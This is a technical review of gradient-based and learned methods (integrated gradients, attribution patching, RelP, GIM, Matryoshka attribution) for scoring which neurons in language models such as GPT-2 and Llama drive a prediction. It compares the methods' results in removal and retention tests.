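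This difference grows in earlier layers, where g also contains the effects of everything downstream. Suppose an early neuron feeds a later, active ReLU neuron with input weights u and output vector v′, and let g′ be the gradient just after the later neuron's layer. This route adds the following term to the early neuron's score:

m (v·u) × (v′·g′)

The first factor, m (v·u), is the inner product from Yu and Ananiadou's search for query neurons, apart from normalisation. It measures how much the early neuron raises the later one's coefficient. The second factor measures how much each unit of that coefficient raises the target's log-probability. If the early neuron lowers the later coefficient by 2, and each unit of that coefficient lowers the target's log-probability by 0.3, the route contributes +0.6. The gradient includes contributions like this one, which the query-neuron search misses,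 as well as influence through attention weights.

### Integrated gradients and saturation

Activation times gradient is a linear estimate, so it is a poor approximation when the output has levelled off, a problem called saturation. Suppose a neuron adds 6 to the target's logit and nothing to the others, which raises the target's probability from 0.27 to 0.99. Removing the neuron would lower the probability by 0.72, but activation times gradient gives only 0.04 because the curve is almost flat at 0.99. For log-probability, the estimate is also 0.04, while the exact change is 1.31.

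Integrated gradients reduce it by measuring the slope at many points between zero and the actual coefficient. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied the method to single neurons with this formula:

score = m × ∫ P′(αm) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

They approximated the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 evenly spaced values of α. This gives the saturated neuron a score of about 0.70, close to the exact 0.72. In the four-token example, the average for log-probability is 1.81, which matches the exact value to two decimal places.

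Dai and colleagues studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks in text, on queries such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They computed the scores for several differently worded prompts about each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them, an average of 4.13 per fact. Setting these "knowledge neurons" to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. A baseline that ranked neurons by activation alone chose a similar number of neurons, but removing those lowered the probability by only 1.47%. Many of the baseline's neurons were also active for unrelated facts. Two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared an average of 1.92 neurons under the baseline and 0.09 under integrated gradients.

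The experiment is good evidence that a score should depend on the target token. Dai and colleagues did not compare integrated gradients with a single activation-times-gradient estimate, so the experiment is weak evidence that the extra computation of integrated gradients is worthwhile.

For one neuron with everything else held fixed, integrating the gradient gives a score of exactly P(m) − P(0), which an experimenter could get from a single rerun without any gradients. The method therefore saves computation only if many neurons share each backward pass, which means scaling them down together. Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact, for nine prompts and a model with 36,864 feed-forward neurons. Treating every neuron separately would take over six million gradient computations per fact, so they presumably scaled many neurons at once. In that case, the scores divide up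 the joint effect of those neurons, and a neuron's share can differ from the effect of removing it alone.

Integrated gradients has several variants because researchers can choose what to scale. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between methods that gradually move the model's input embeddings from one prompt to another and methods that change the internal activations directly. When the embeddings move, all neurons change as they would in response to the changing input. Two papers that both report "integrated gradients" may therefore have computed different quantities.

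### Attribution patching

Removal need not mean setting a neuron to zero. In activation patching, an experimenter replaces a component's activation with its value from a second prompt, such as one with a different correct answer. Attribution patching estimates the result from the gradient:

change in output ≈ (m′ − m) × gradient

Here m′ is the activation on the second prompt. If m′ is zero, the estimate is activation times gradient with the sign reversed. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that attribution patching is a renamed version of "input times gradient", an older method for explaining neural networks, and is equivalent to integrated gradients with a single step. The equivalence to integrated gradients depends on where the gradient is taken. Arora and colleagues note that one common implementation uses the gradient at the second prompt instead of the first.

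Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching as a filter. It ranks all components after two forward passes and one backward pass, and the experimenter then patches the highest-ranked ones exactly. This removes false positives with relatively few reruns. Checking the top 1,000 neurons in Llama-7B, for instance, would take 1,000 reruns instead of 352,256. In their experiments, attribution patching found the most important components with fewer runs than every other method except their improved version of it.

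However, the filter cannot recover neurons whose estimated effect is wrongly close to zero. Kramár and colleagues identify two common causes, one of which is saturated attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions and gives one of them a weight of 0.99. If patching lowers the attention score behind that weight by 6, the weight falls by 0.79, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.06. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

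The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is 1.00 and its effect through later layers is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. This helps find important neurons, but the average no longer shows whether their effect on the target is positive or negative.

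### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula for attribution patching but changes how the backward pass treats some operations. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the new rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a network's output among its parts so that the shares add up to the whole. The forward pass stays the same, as do the ordinary gradients through linear layers. The changes are as follows:

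- Normalisation: treat the scaling factor as a constant.
- Activation functions: use the ratio of output to input instead of the slope.
- Gated layers: halve the gradient through the multiplication.
- Attention (optional): treat the attention weights as constants.

The rule for normalisation holds the scaling factor constant so that the components' contributions don't cancel. With ordinary gradients, the scores of everything in the residual stream add up to roughly zero, because doubling the whole stream leaves its normalised version almost unchanged.

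The rule for activation functions helps where the slope is misleading. Swish turns an input of −1.28 into −0.28, which is close to the lowest point of its curve, so the slope there is almost zero. Input times slope therefore gives about zero, although setting the input to zero would change the output by 0.28. The rule replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, which is 0.22, and multiplying this by −1.28 gives the correct −0.28.

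Halving the gradient in gated layers divides the total correctly among all contributors, but it can understate the effect of removing only one, which makes it harder to justify for a removal test. Suppose a gated layer multiplies two factors, 3 and 2, to get 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results gives 12, and Arora and colleagues prove that halving the gradient restores the correct total. Now suppose that one early neuron supplies a tenth of each factor. Removing it leaves 2.7 × 1.8 = 4.86, a fall of 1.14. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 1.2, while the halved gradient predicts 0.6.

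Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP against exact activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts such as "After Tom and Anna went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Anna". The second prompt in each pair swapped the names' roles. They measured the difference between the logits of the two names and calculated the correlation between each method's estimates and the true effects. A correlation of 1 means that the estimates rise in exact proportion to the true effects.

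| Model | Feed-forward outputs: attribution patching | Feed-forward outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: attribution patching | Attention outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

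RelP's advantage is large for the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching is no better than guessing, but small for Gemma2-2B. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the scores over all dimensions of each feed-forward output, so these correlations do not show how accurately RelP ranks single neurons. A few large errors can also greatly lower a correlation. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching was particularly unreliable for the first feed-forward layer, which acts almost as an extension of the token embedding.

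*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that RelP and eight-step integrated gradients agreed on 44 of the 50 highest-ranked neurons in Pythia-1B. The study's version of RelP blocked the gradient through later feed-forward layers, so it left out part of the total effect. Allowing that gradient through kept 42 of the top 50 neurons but only 356 of the top 1,024. Blocking the gradient would therefore matter little in a test that removes a few dozen neurons, but a great deal in one that removes a thousand. Agreement between two gradient methods is weaker evidence than agreement with actual removals, because both methods could make the same errors.

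### Finding the neurons behind subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues applied these scores to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with a verb that agrees with the subject, in this case "have" rather than "has". Each phrase was paired with one that changed the subject's number, such as "The secretary near the cars". They used four sentence types, computing average scores from 300 pairs of each type and testing the resulting neurons on 40 further pairs.

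The main test was a retention test, which reverses the removal test by keeping the top-ranked neurons and replacing the activations of all the others with their averages. The result, called faithfulness, is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains. A second test replaced the activations of the top-ranked neurons and kept the rest, to check whether the preference disappeared.

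The results depended heavily on the choice of unit. Arora and colleagues tested both the neurons' coefficients, which they call MLP activations, and the entries of the vector that the feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream (the MLP output). With integrated gradients, about a hundred times fewer coefficients than output entries were enough. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the activation function acts on each coefficient separately, which favors distinct roles for individual neurons. Each entry of the output vector, by contrast, mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer.

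This may explain a much less encouraging result from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who needed roughly 1,500 neurons to recover half of Pythia-70M's performance on a similar agreement task. Arora and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind used entries of MLP outputs as their "neurons". The models also differ greatly in size, so the choice of unit is probably only part of the explanation.

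Using RelP instead of integrated gradients improved the results further. About 200 neurons were then enough for almost complete faithfulness, and replacing those 200 removed almost all of the preference for the correct verb. RelP needed one backward pass per example, while integrated gradients needed ten. RelP kept its advantage when Arora and colleagues computed scores from single prompts instead of pairs, with a baseline of zero.

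The figure of 200 needs qualifying because Arora and colleagues counted the same neuron at two token positions as two units, and their test sentences followed the same templates as the sentences used for scoring. On a broader benchmark with larger components, the advantage over simpler methods disappeared. RelP and a version of attribution patching for the connections between components both averaged an error of 0.08 over five tasks, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients.

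Arora and colleagues also used the rule that holds attention weights constant, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left out of their comparison with patching. This rule makes the score miss neurons whose effect comes from changing where a head attends. Such neurons might be important for prompts like "The capital of France is", where Yu and colleagues found that intermediate layers acted largely through attention weights.

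High scores can still identify neurons with large individual effects. In a separate experiment, Arora and colleagues used 50 questions about state capitals, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They varied the activation of a high-scoring neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal value, and in most cases could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state itself.

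### Sending the target backward

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea but starts from the target token's output embedding. LTP passes this vector backward through simplified versions of the layers to produce an "effective target" at every point in the residual stream. A component's score is the inner product of its output with the effective target at that point. For a neuron, this is again m v·g, but LTP calculates g differently. It splits the weight equally between the two input paths in gated layers, and between the content a head copies and the choice of where it attends in attention.

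On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing components in the order given by LTP or by attribution patching destroyed the prediction almost at once. Both methods had a disruption score of 0.00 (lower is better), so the removal test could not distinguish them. In a retention test, LTP scored 123.5 and attribution patching 81.4. Scores above 100 are possible because leaving out harmful components can raise the target's probability above its original value. On the task with two names, however, simply ranking attention heads by activation size did better than LTP in the retention test, scoring 93.1 against 86.9.

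Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP with exact patching for all 1,024 attention heads, using 200 prompts from the task with two names. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. They did not report such a check for neurons. LTP scores contributions to the target's logit instead of its probability, which avoids saturation in the final softmax. Like the raw logit score, it therefore misses components that help the target by suppressing its competitors.

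### Where the estimates break down

All of these scores approximate some part of the model as linear. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the curvature of the output, meaning how quickly its slope changes as an activation changes, and found that most of the resulting error arises in the layers after the patched component. In three models, the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with only the activation function's curvature produced errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

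Zhang and Wang therefore add a second-order term that reflects the curvature of the whole network. In the four-token example, this changes the estimate from 1.61 to 1.92. The exact value is 1.81, so the error falls from 0.21 to 0.11, but the estimate is now too high instead of too low. Dividing the change into several steps makes the correction more accurate, and with five steps it reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. If the ratio of the correction to the first estimate is close to 1, the original score may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. A researcher can compute this ratio before running any exact removals, but each component needs its own correction, so the method is better suited to a shortlist than to every neuron in a model.

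Depth makes the problem worse, because a gradient passes through many nonlinear operations on its way back to an early layer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues blame noisy gradients in large models for much of attribution patching's weakness. The correlation between their own method, RelP, and exact patching was above 0.94 for the feed-forward outputs of every smaller model they tested, but only 0.62 for those of Qwen2-7B, the largest. Gradient scores that work well in GPT-2 may therefore be considerably less accurate in the larger models that researchers now study.

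Even if we knew the exact effect of removing each neuron alone, we could not use those scores alone to determine which ten neurons to remove together. Suppose two early neurons each add 2 to the input of a later ReLU neuron, and everything else adds −3. The later neuron's input and output are then both 1. Removing either early neuron, or both, lowers that output to 0, a fall of 1. But adding the two exact scores predicts a fall of 2, and adding the two gradient estimates predicts a fall of 4.

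Correcting for such interactions would require terms for pairs of neurons as well as for single neurons. Llama-7B has about 62 billion pairs of feed-forward neurons, and some interactions involve more than two neurons.

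## Importance as a property of groups: redundancy, self-repair and learned rankings

Adding up single-neuron scores overstates a joint effect when a later neuron needs both of its inputs. When either input is enough, the same sum understates it. Suppose that neurons A and B both feed a later step, which adds 4 to the target's logit as long as at least one of them is active, and that neuron C adds 0.5 to the same logit on its own. Removing them in every combination gives these results:

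| Neurons removed | Fall in the target's logit |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0.5 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.5 |
| A and B | 4 |
| All three | 4.5 |

An exact score for single neurons ranks C first, with A and B tied at zero. Activation times gradient also scores A and B at zero, because slightly weakening one of them changes nothing while the other is active. A removal test with k = 2 would therefore remove C and either A or B, which would lower the logit by 0.5, whereas removing A and B would lower it by 4.

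No single ranking is right for every k in this example. The most damaging neuron to remove is C, but the most damaging pair is A and B. A retention test gives yet another order. Keeping only A preserves 4 of the 4.5, and the best neuron to add next is C, since B contributes nothing while A is present. Testing every possible set is infeasible in a real model, because the feed-forward neurons of Llama-7B form about 8 × 10⁴⁸ sets of ten.

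### The neurons that follow "an"

The six-neuron group that makes Llama-3.1-8B follow "an" with a vowel behaves much like A and B. Shilov and colleagues found it without looking for that behaviour. They ran ten million prompts and scored every neuron by the absolute value of activation times gradient for the model's top token. They took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict. A clustering algorithm then split this network into groups, which they tested on new prompts.

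They measured effects by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original predictions p and its predictions q after an intervention:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w)), summed over every token w in the vocabulary

The divergence is zero if p and q are identical, and it grows as q gives less probability to tokens that are likely under p. If the model was originally certain of one token, the divergence equals the fall in that token's log-probability. A divergence of 0.06 would then mean that the token's probability fell from 1 to 0.94, and 4.56 would mean that it fell to about 0.01.

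To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group had passed their earlier tests. They zeroed all the other feed-forward neurons in the group's six layers, except for four that score highly on a large share of all prompts. They then tried all 64 combinations of the six, including these:

| Group members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
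| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layer 14 and layer 5 | 0.07 |
| Layer 5 and layer 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron is the strongest by itself, since keeping it alone recovers most of the group's effect. But removing it from the full group changes almost nothing, because the neurons in layers 5 and 12 can nearly replace it. Removing the six neurons one at a time could not show that they differ greatly in strength.

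Other groups depend on one member. Seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe" in a warning about malware. Removing one of these neurons, in layer 23, raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A ranking based on single removals would put that neuron at or near the top, so whether such a ranking works depends on how a model implements the behaviour.

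These figures describe the groups at their best, because each group was tested on prompts it had already passed. The result for "an" also holds more widely. Shilov and colleagues kept only the six neurons and the four general ones, out of 86,016 in those layers, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" that were chosen without regard to the group. The median divergence was 0.053. It is less clear how common such groups are. Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with about 3% for groups with shuffled members. The method could have missed groups on the other prompts, or the predictions there may depend on too many neurons for any small group to account for them.

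A single-neuron score found the "an" group despite its redundancy. One likely reason is that Shilov and colleagues took the top five neurons from each layer, so a neuron with a small score could qualify if the others in its layer scored even lower. The usual removal test takes the top k from the whole model for a single prompt, so weakly scoring members of a group are less likely to be selected together.

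### Self-repair

Redundant neurons are already active in the normal run, whereas self-repair happens in response to the removal. McGrath and colleagues named self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023, after they removed one attention layer and found that another layer made up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda studied it in individual attention heads in 2024. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) lists three sources of self-repair from earlier work and adds a fourth.

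Backup heads contribute little until the head that normally does the job stops working. Because they then compensate, removing the main head alone understates its importance. Attribution scores computed on the normal run are also near zero for the backups, so a top-k removal test usually leaves them in place. Removing the main head and its backups together hurts the prediction more than their separate effects suggest.

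Erasure neurons, in late feed-forward layers, reduce the logit of a token that earlier layers have promoted. When an experimenter removes a component that promotes the token, these neurons reduce the logit by less, which also makes the removed component look less important.

Normalisation can make the measured effect of removing a component too small or too large. Suppose a component adds a vector of length 6 to the final residual stream, at right angles to the rest, which has length 8. Removing the component shortens the stream from 10 to 8, so normalisation magnifies what remains by a quarter. If the component contributed 2 to the target's lead over its closest competitor and the rest contributed 6, the lead falls from 8 to 7.5 instead of to 6. If the rest contributed −6, the lead falls from −4 to −7.5, a drop of almost twice the component's own contribution. The test therefore understates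 the component's effect on prompts where the rest of the model puts the target ahead, and overstates it where the rest puts the target behind. Understatement is probably more common, because many tests include only prompts that the model already answers correctly.

Edin and colleagues identified the source as the softmax that turns a head's attention scores into weights that sum to one. Suppose a head gives two positions a weight of 0.5 each, and both hold the same content. If an experimenter suppresses one position's attention score, its weight moves to the other position and the head's output stays the same. The output changes only if the experimenter suppresses both scores. A neuron that matters because it steers the head towards one of these positions will therefore seem unimportant when removed alone.

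Gradients have the same problem. For an attention score a_j, Edin and colleagues derive

gradient = s_j · Σₖ sₖ (g_j − gₖ)

where s is a position's weight and g is how much the output would change per unit of weight at that position. If all the positions with sizeable weights are equally useful, the differences g_j − gₖ are zero for those positions, and the terms for all other positions are tiny because their weights are tiny. The gradient is close to zero even though the output depends on the head attending to one of these positions.

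Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern among the most important 1% of attention weights and found it in every input, on average between 65 and 1,200 times depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds they chose for convenience, so their comparison of removals is more informative. In the cases they had identified, suppressing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a greater effect than the sum of the effects of suppressing each one alone.

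Self-repair may affect some scores more than others, which makes them harder to compare. An early component has more layers after it that could compensate for its removal than a late one does. A removal test could therefore favour scores that select late neurons, even if early neurons contribute as much in the normal run. Retention tests should be less affected by backup heads and erasure neurons, because these tests disable most of the components that could compensate.

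### Gradients that anticipate joint changes

Edin and colleagues explain their remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), with an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him. Stopping one soldier would not have saved the prisoner, so if we tested the soldiers one at a time, we would conclude that neither was responsible. GIM tries to estimate what would happen if several interacting parts changed together.

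GIM changes only the backward pass, in three ways. It treats the scaling factor in normalisation as constant and halves the gradient through multiplications, as relevance patching does. The third change is new. When the gradient passes through an attention softmax, GIM divides the attention scores by 2 and recomputes the weights, which makes them more even.

Suppose three positions have attention weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the first two have a value of 1 while the third has a value of 0. The ordinary gradient of the output with respect to the first attention score is 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01. Dividing the scores by 2 changes the weights to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09 and roughly doubles the gradient. The third position now has enough weight for the gradient to reflect the effect of moving attention away from both useful positions.

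The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests how well methods find the parts of a model responsible for a task. In a retention test of how well methods rank the connections between components, where higher scores are better, GIM averaged 2.13 over 11 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for attribution patching. Edin and colleagues also computed a second measure from the absolute values of the scores, on which GIM and integrated gradients were about equal. They suggest that GIM's advantage comes from distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones.

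The new softmax rule may account for little of that advantage. Edin and colleagues left out each of the three changes in turn and tested the resulting attribution scores by removing the highest-ranked input words. With Llama-3.2-1B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the full method achieved 0.69. Without the constant scaling factor the result was 0.36, without the halving 0.45, and without the softmax rule 0.68. For one of the Qwen models on a fact-checking task, leaving out the softmax rule improved the result from 0.51 to 0.62. The rule made more difference in some of the matching retention tests, but not for every model.

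GIM also assumes that any change to a component affects all the interacting attention scores at once. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive because a neuron might affect only one of those scores, in which case the right estimate is the effect of changing that score alone. A top-k removal test changes exactly the k chosen components, but GIM computes its scores before anyone has chosen them. Holding the scaling factor constant creates another mismatch, because the model rescales its residual stream after a real removal.

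### Learning which components to keep

Mask learning searches for a good set directly. Every component gets a weight α between 0 and 1, and the model runs with a mixture:

output used = α × the component's own output + (1 − α) × a replacement value

Training adjusts only the weights α, by gradient descent, and keeps the model's own parameters fixed. The loss combines the model's error on the task with a penalty for keeping many components. All the weights change together, so the gradient for one component's weight depends on the current weights of all the others.

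The penalty is hard to set, and training can be unstable. Each penalty also yields a set of one size, whereas a top-k test needs an ordering that works for any k. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method, MAttr for short, that drops the penalty and learns an ordering instead. All scores start at zero, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random budget k between 1 and one less than the number of components.
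2. Draw a pair of prompts with different correct answers.
3. Turn the scores s into weights with α = σ(s + c), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant c is the same for every component, and the method chooses it so that the weights add up to k.
4. Run the model on the first prompt, mixing each component's output with its value from the second prompt according to α.
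5. Measure how strongly the model still prefers the first prompt's answer to the second's.
6. Adjust the scores to strengthen that preference.

With scores of 2, 0 and −2, for example, a budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Increasing the budget raises every weight and never changes their order, so the set for a larger budget contains the set for a smaller one. In each update, a component's score rises if increasing its weight slightly would help more than doing the same for a typical component near the current cut-off.

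Before the first update, all scores are zero and every component has the same weight, so a random budget scales all components together by a random amount. *Matryoshka attribution* proves that with plain gradient descent, the expected first update is proportional to integrated gradients minus their average over all components, with the middle of the path weighted most heavily.

Scaling all the neurons together already helps with redundancy. In the example with neurons A, B and C, suppose the later step's output rises in proportion to the combined activation of A and B until it reaches its maximum of 4, which either neuron can produce alone at full strength. As all three neurons shrink together, that output starts to fall once A and B drop below half strength. Integrated gradients then give A and B a score of 2 each and C a score of 0.5, so the two neurons that seemed useless when removed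 one at a time rank highest.

Later updates differ from integrated gradients because the top-ranked components are by then mostly kept and the low-ranked ones mostly replaced. The gradient increasingly measures what a component adds to those already kept. This suits a retention test, but not necessarily a removal test. If A and B are redundant and A is already kept, B adds nothing, so training doesn't push B toward the top. Removing the top-ranked neurons might then remove A but leave B, which can compensate for the loss. A ranking for removal tests would need a loss based on the removed set.

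The method also assumes that one ranking works for any number of components kept. Evidence from two older mask-learning methods suggests that this assumption does little harm in retention tests on attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. Both methods trained a separate mask for each size, so the sets did not have to overlap. On average, however, 97% of the components in a smaller set also appeared in the larger one for differentiable binary masking, and 90% for Node Pruning.

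### How well the learned rankings do

The main results come from retention tests. The tests of heads and feed-forward blocks cover 12 combinations of models and tasks, and the tests of single neurons cover eight agreement and arithmetic tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. The area score is the share of the model's original preference that survives, averaged over all set sizes, and large sets dominate it. Compactness gives small sets more weight and counts how often the model still prefers the right answer.

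| Ranking | Heads and blocks: area score | Neurons: area score | Neurons: compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Replacing one component at a time | 1.14 | not tested | not tested |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 1.29 | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Differentiable binary masking | 1.47 | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| MAttr | 2.06 | 6.22 | 0.56 |
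| MAttr with more small budgets | 1.86 | 3.90 | 0.62 |

The results of replacing one component at a time support the view that importance belongs to sets of components. This method measures each component's individual effect exactly and requires at least 63,000 runs per task, but it produced a worse ranking than integrated gradients or any of the learned masks. MAttr needed 500 training steps for heads and blocks. Its ranking agreed with those of weaker gradient methods about attention heads but not about feed-forward blocks, where attribution patching had also matched exact patching poorly in GPT-2.

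GIM's advantage largely disappeared in this comparison. On heads and blocks it scored 1.31, against 1.30 for integrated gradients on the same validation prompts. Edin and colleagues had ranked connections, so the results do not conflict, but GIM's lead evidently depends on what researchers rank.

The area score may favor MAttr, which trains on almost exactly what the score measures, the preference for the right answer averaged over random set sizes. Gradient methods get no such training. MAttr's area score of 6.22 means that with only the selected neurons kept, the preference for the right answer was about six times as strong as in the intact model, on average over set sizes. This is largely because MAttr leaves out neurons that oppose the right answer, so the kept set no longer reproduces the model's own prediction.

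Memorising the training prompts does not explain the result, because all the figures in the table come from separate test prompts. MAttr also leads the benchmark's official ranking, which uses a secret test set, with a score of 5.6 for connections between components, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The choice of training objective does not fully explain the result either, since the older mask-learning methods trained on the same preference and did worse. Training these methods at many sizes and combining the results brought them within 0.21 of MAttr on heads and blocks, but took about 50 times as much compute.

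However, testing on new prompts cannot show whether a method has merely adapted to the measure. Compactness is a better check, because MAttr does not train on it directly. *Matryoshka attribution* includes a version without learning, which should amount to a form of integrated gradients. For neurons, learning raised the area score from 1.51 to 6.22 but lowered compactness from 0.60 to 0.56. For heads and blocks, compactness on the validation prompts was 0.47 without learning and 0.48 with it. Most of the gain from learning is therefore on the area score, which it optimises.

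The weak result for small sets may arise because the method rarely draws small budgets. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, so a budget drawn uniformly from that range is 1,000 or less about once in 460 steps, or 11 times in the 5,000 steps used for neurons. The true number is smaller because the method counts the same neuron separately at each token position. A budget of ten, as in Yu and Ananiadou's removal test, would almost never come up. Drawing small budgets more often, as in the last row of the table, raised compactness slightly above that of integrated gradients but lowered the area score by more than a third.

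Transfer between tasks gives some independent support for the learned rankings. For heads and blocks in Llama, rankings learned on one task often worked on related ones, such as subtraction, addition and questions about months. All three tasks gave high scores to the same two attention heads, in layers 15 and 16, which earlier work on arithmetic had also identified. Transfer was better between tasks whose scores were more strongly correlated. Rankings that merely fit quirks of one dataset would be unlikely to show this pattern. The transfer tests did not cover single neurons, where there are far more possible sets and a trained ranking could more easily fit such quirks.

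The scores are also less detailed than those from a single prompt. MAttr learns one ranking for a whole task, whereas Yu and Ananiadou chose ten neurons separately for each sentence. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights α unchanged, so a score only determines a component's place in the ranking and can't be read as an amount of log-probability.

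## What direct comparisons of the scores have found

Yu and Ananiadou ran the same removal test on all eight of their scores, so the results are directly comparable. For each score, they removed the ten highest-ranked feed-forward neurons on each of their trivia prompts, which cover six kinds of fact.

### Eight scores on the same facts

The table gives the averages for the correct answer after each removal. Lower values mean that a score found more important neurons.

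| Score used to choose the ten neurons | GPT2-large: MRR | GPT2-large: probability | GPT2-large: log-probability | Llama-7B: MRR | Llama-7B: probability | Llama-7B: log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0.361 | 7.1% | −3.15 | 0.551 | 21.5% | −2.24 |
| Log-probability increase | 0.201 | 3.4% | −4.06 | 0.312 | 9.2% | −3.91 |
| Probability increase | 0.219 | 3.7% | −3.92 | 0.345 | 10.0% | −3.57 |
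| Log-probability from the output alone | 0.214 | 3.6% | −3.91 | 0.339 | 10.8% | −3.35 |
| Weighted inverse rank | 0.232 | 4.0% | −3.80 | 0.389 | 13.0% | −3.06 |
| Inverse rank | 0.306 | 5.8% | −3.40 | 0.493 | 18.1% | −2.49 |
| Norm | 0.363 | 7.1% | −3.14 | 0.549 | 21.3% | −2.25 |
| Weighted norm | 0.394 | 8.1% | −3.06 | 0.523 | 22.6% | −2.39 |
| Coefficient | 0.439 | 8.6% | −3.10 | 0.529 | 22.9% | −2.35 |

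Log-probability increase did best on every measure in both models. In Llama-7B, removing its top-ranked components cut the answer's average probability by 57%, compared with 40% for weighted inverse rank.

Comparing the rows also shows roughly how much each part of a score contributes. In Llama-7B, choosing neurons by coefficient alone left the answer at 22.9%, and choosing them by token rank alone left it at 18.1%. Multiplying the two brought it down to 13.0%. Using the log-probability from the neuron's output, which also reflects the margin between tokens, brought it to 10.8%, and taking the residual stream into account brought it to 9.2%. In GPT2-large, the corresponding figures are 8.6%, 5.8%, 4.0%, 3.6% and 3.4%. Most of the gain therefore comes from combining a neuron's coefficient with the tokens it favours. Taking the residual stream into account also helps, but in GPT2-large it lowers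 the figure by only 0.2 percentage points.

Removing the neurons with the largest coefficients or weighted norms raised the correct answer's probability in both models, and that probability had plenty of room to rise. GPT2-large's MRR of 0.361 means that it ranked the correct answer first on at most 36% of the prompts. On the others, the most active neurons may well have promoted a competing token, as Yu and Ananiadou suggest. Suppose a model gives the leading competitor a probability of 50% and the correct answer 10%, and one neuron adds 1 to the competitor's logit only. Removing that neuron raises the correct answer's probability to 14.6% without changing the answer's logit. Checking which tokens the removed neurons promoted would test this explanation.

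The same score comes first on MRR, probability and log-probability, but the order of the other scores varies. In Llama-7B, scoring by log-probability from the output alone does better than scoring by probability increase on MRR, but worse on probability and log-probability. The norm comes last on MRR and log-probability, but ahead of the coefficient and the weighted norm on probability.

The range of layers that a score's top-ranked neurons come from does not fully explain how well the score performs. In Llama-7B, the top neurons by probability increase came from layers 23 to 31, while those by log-probability increase and by log-probability from the output alone came from layers 17 to 31. Log-probability from the output alone still did not clearly outperform probability increase, as it should have if a wider range were enough.

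The table has no random baseline. Yu and Ananiadou report random removals only for larger sets, where removing 1,000 random neurons lowered MRR by 0.8% and probability by 1.1%. Removing ten random neurons would presumably have changed almost nothing. The norm row supports this, since the norm selects the same ten neurons for every prompt and removing them had hardly any effect.

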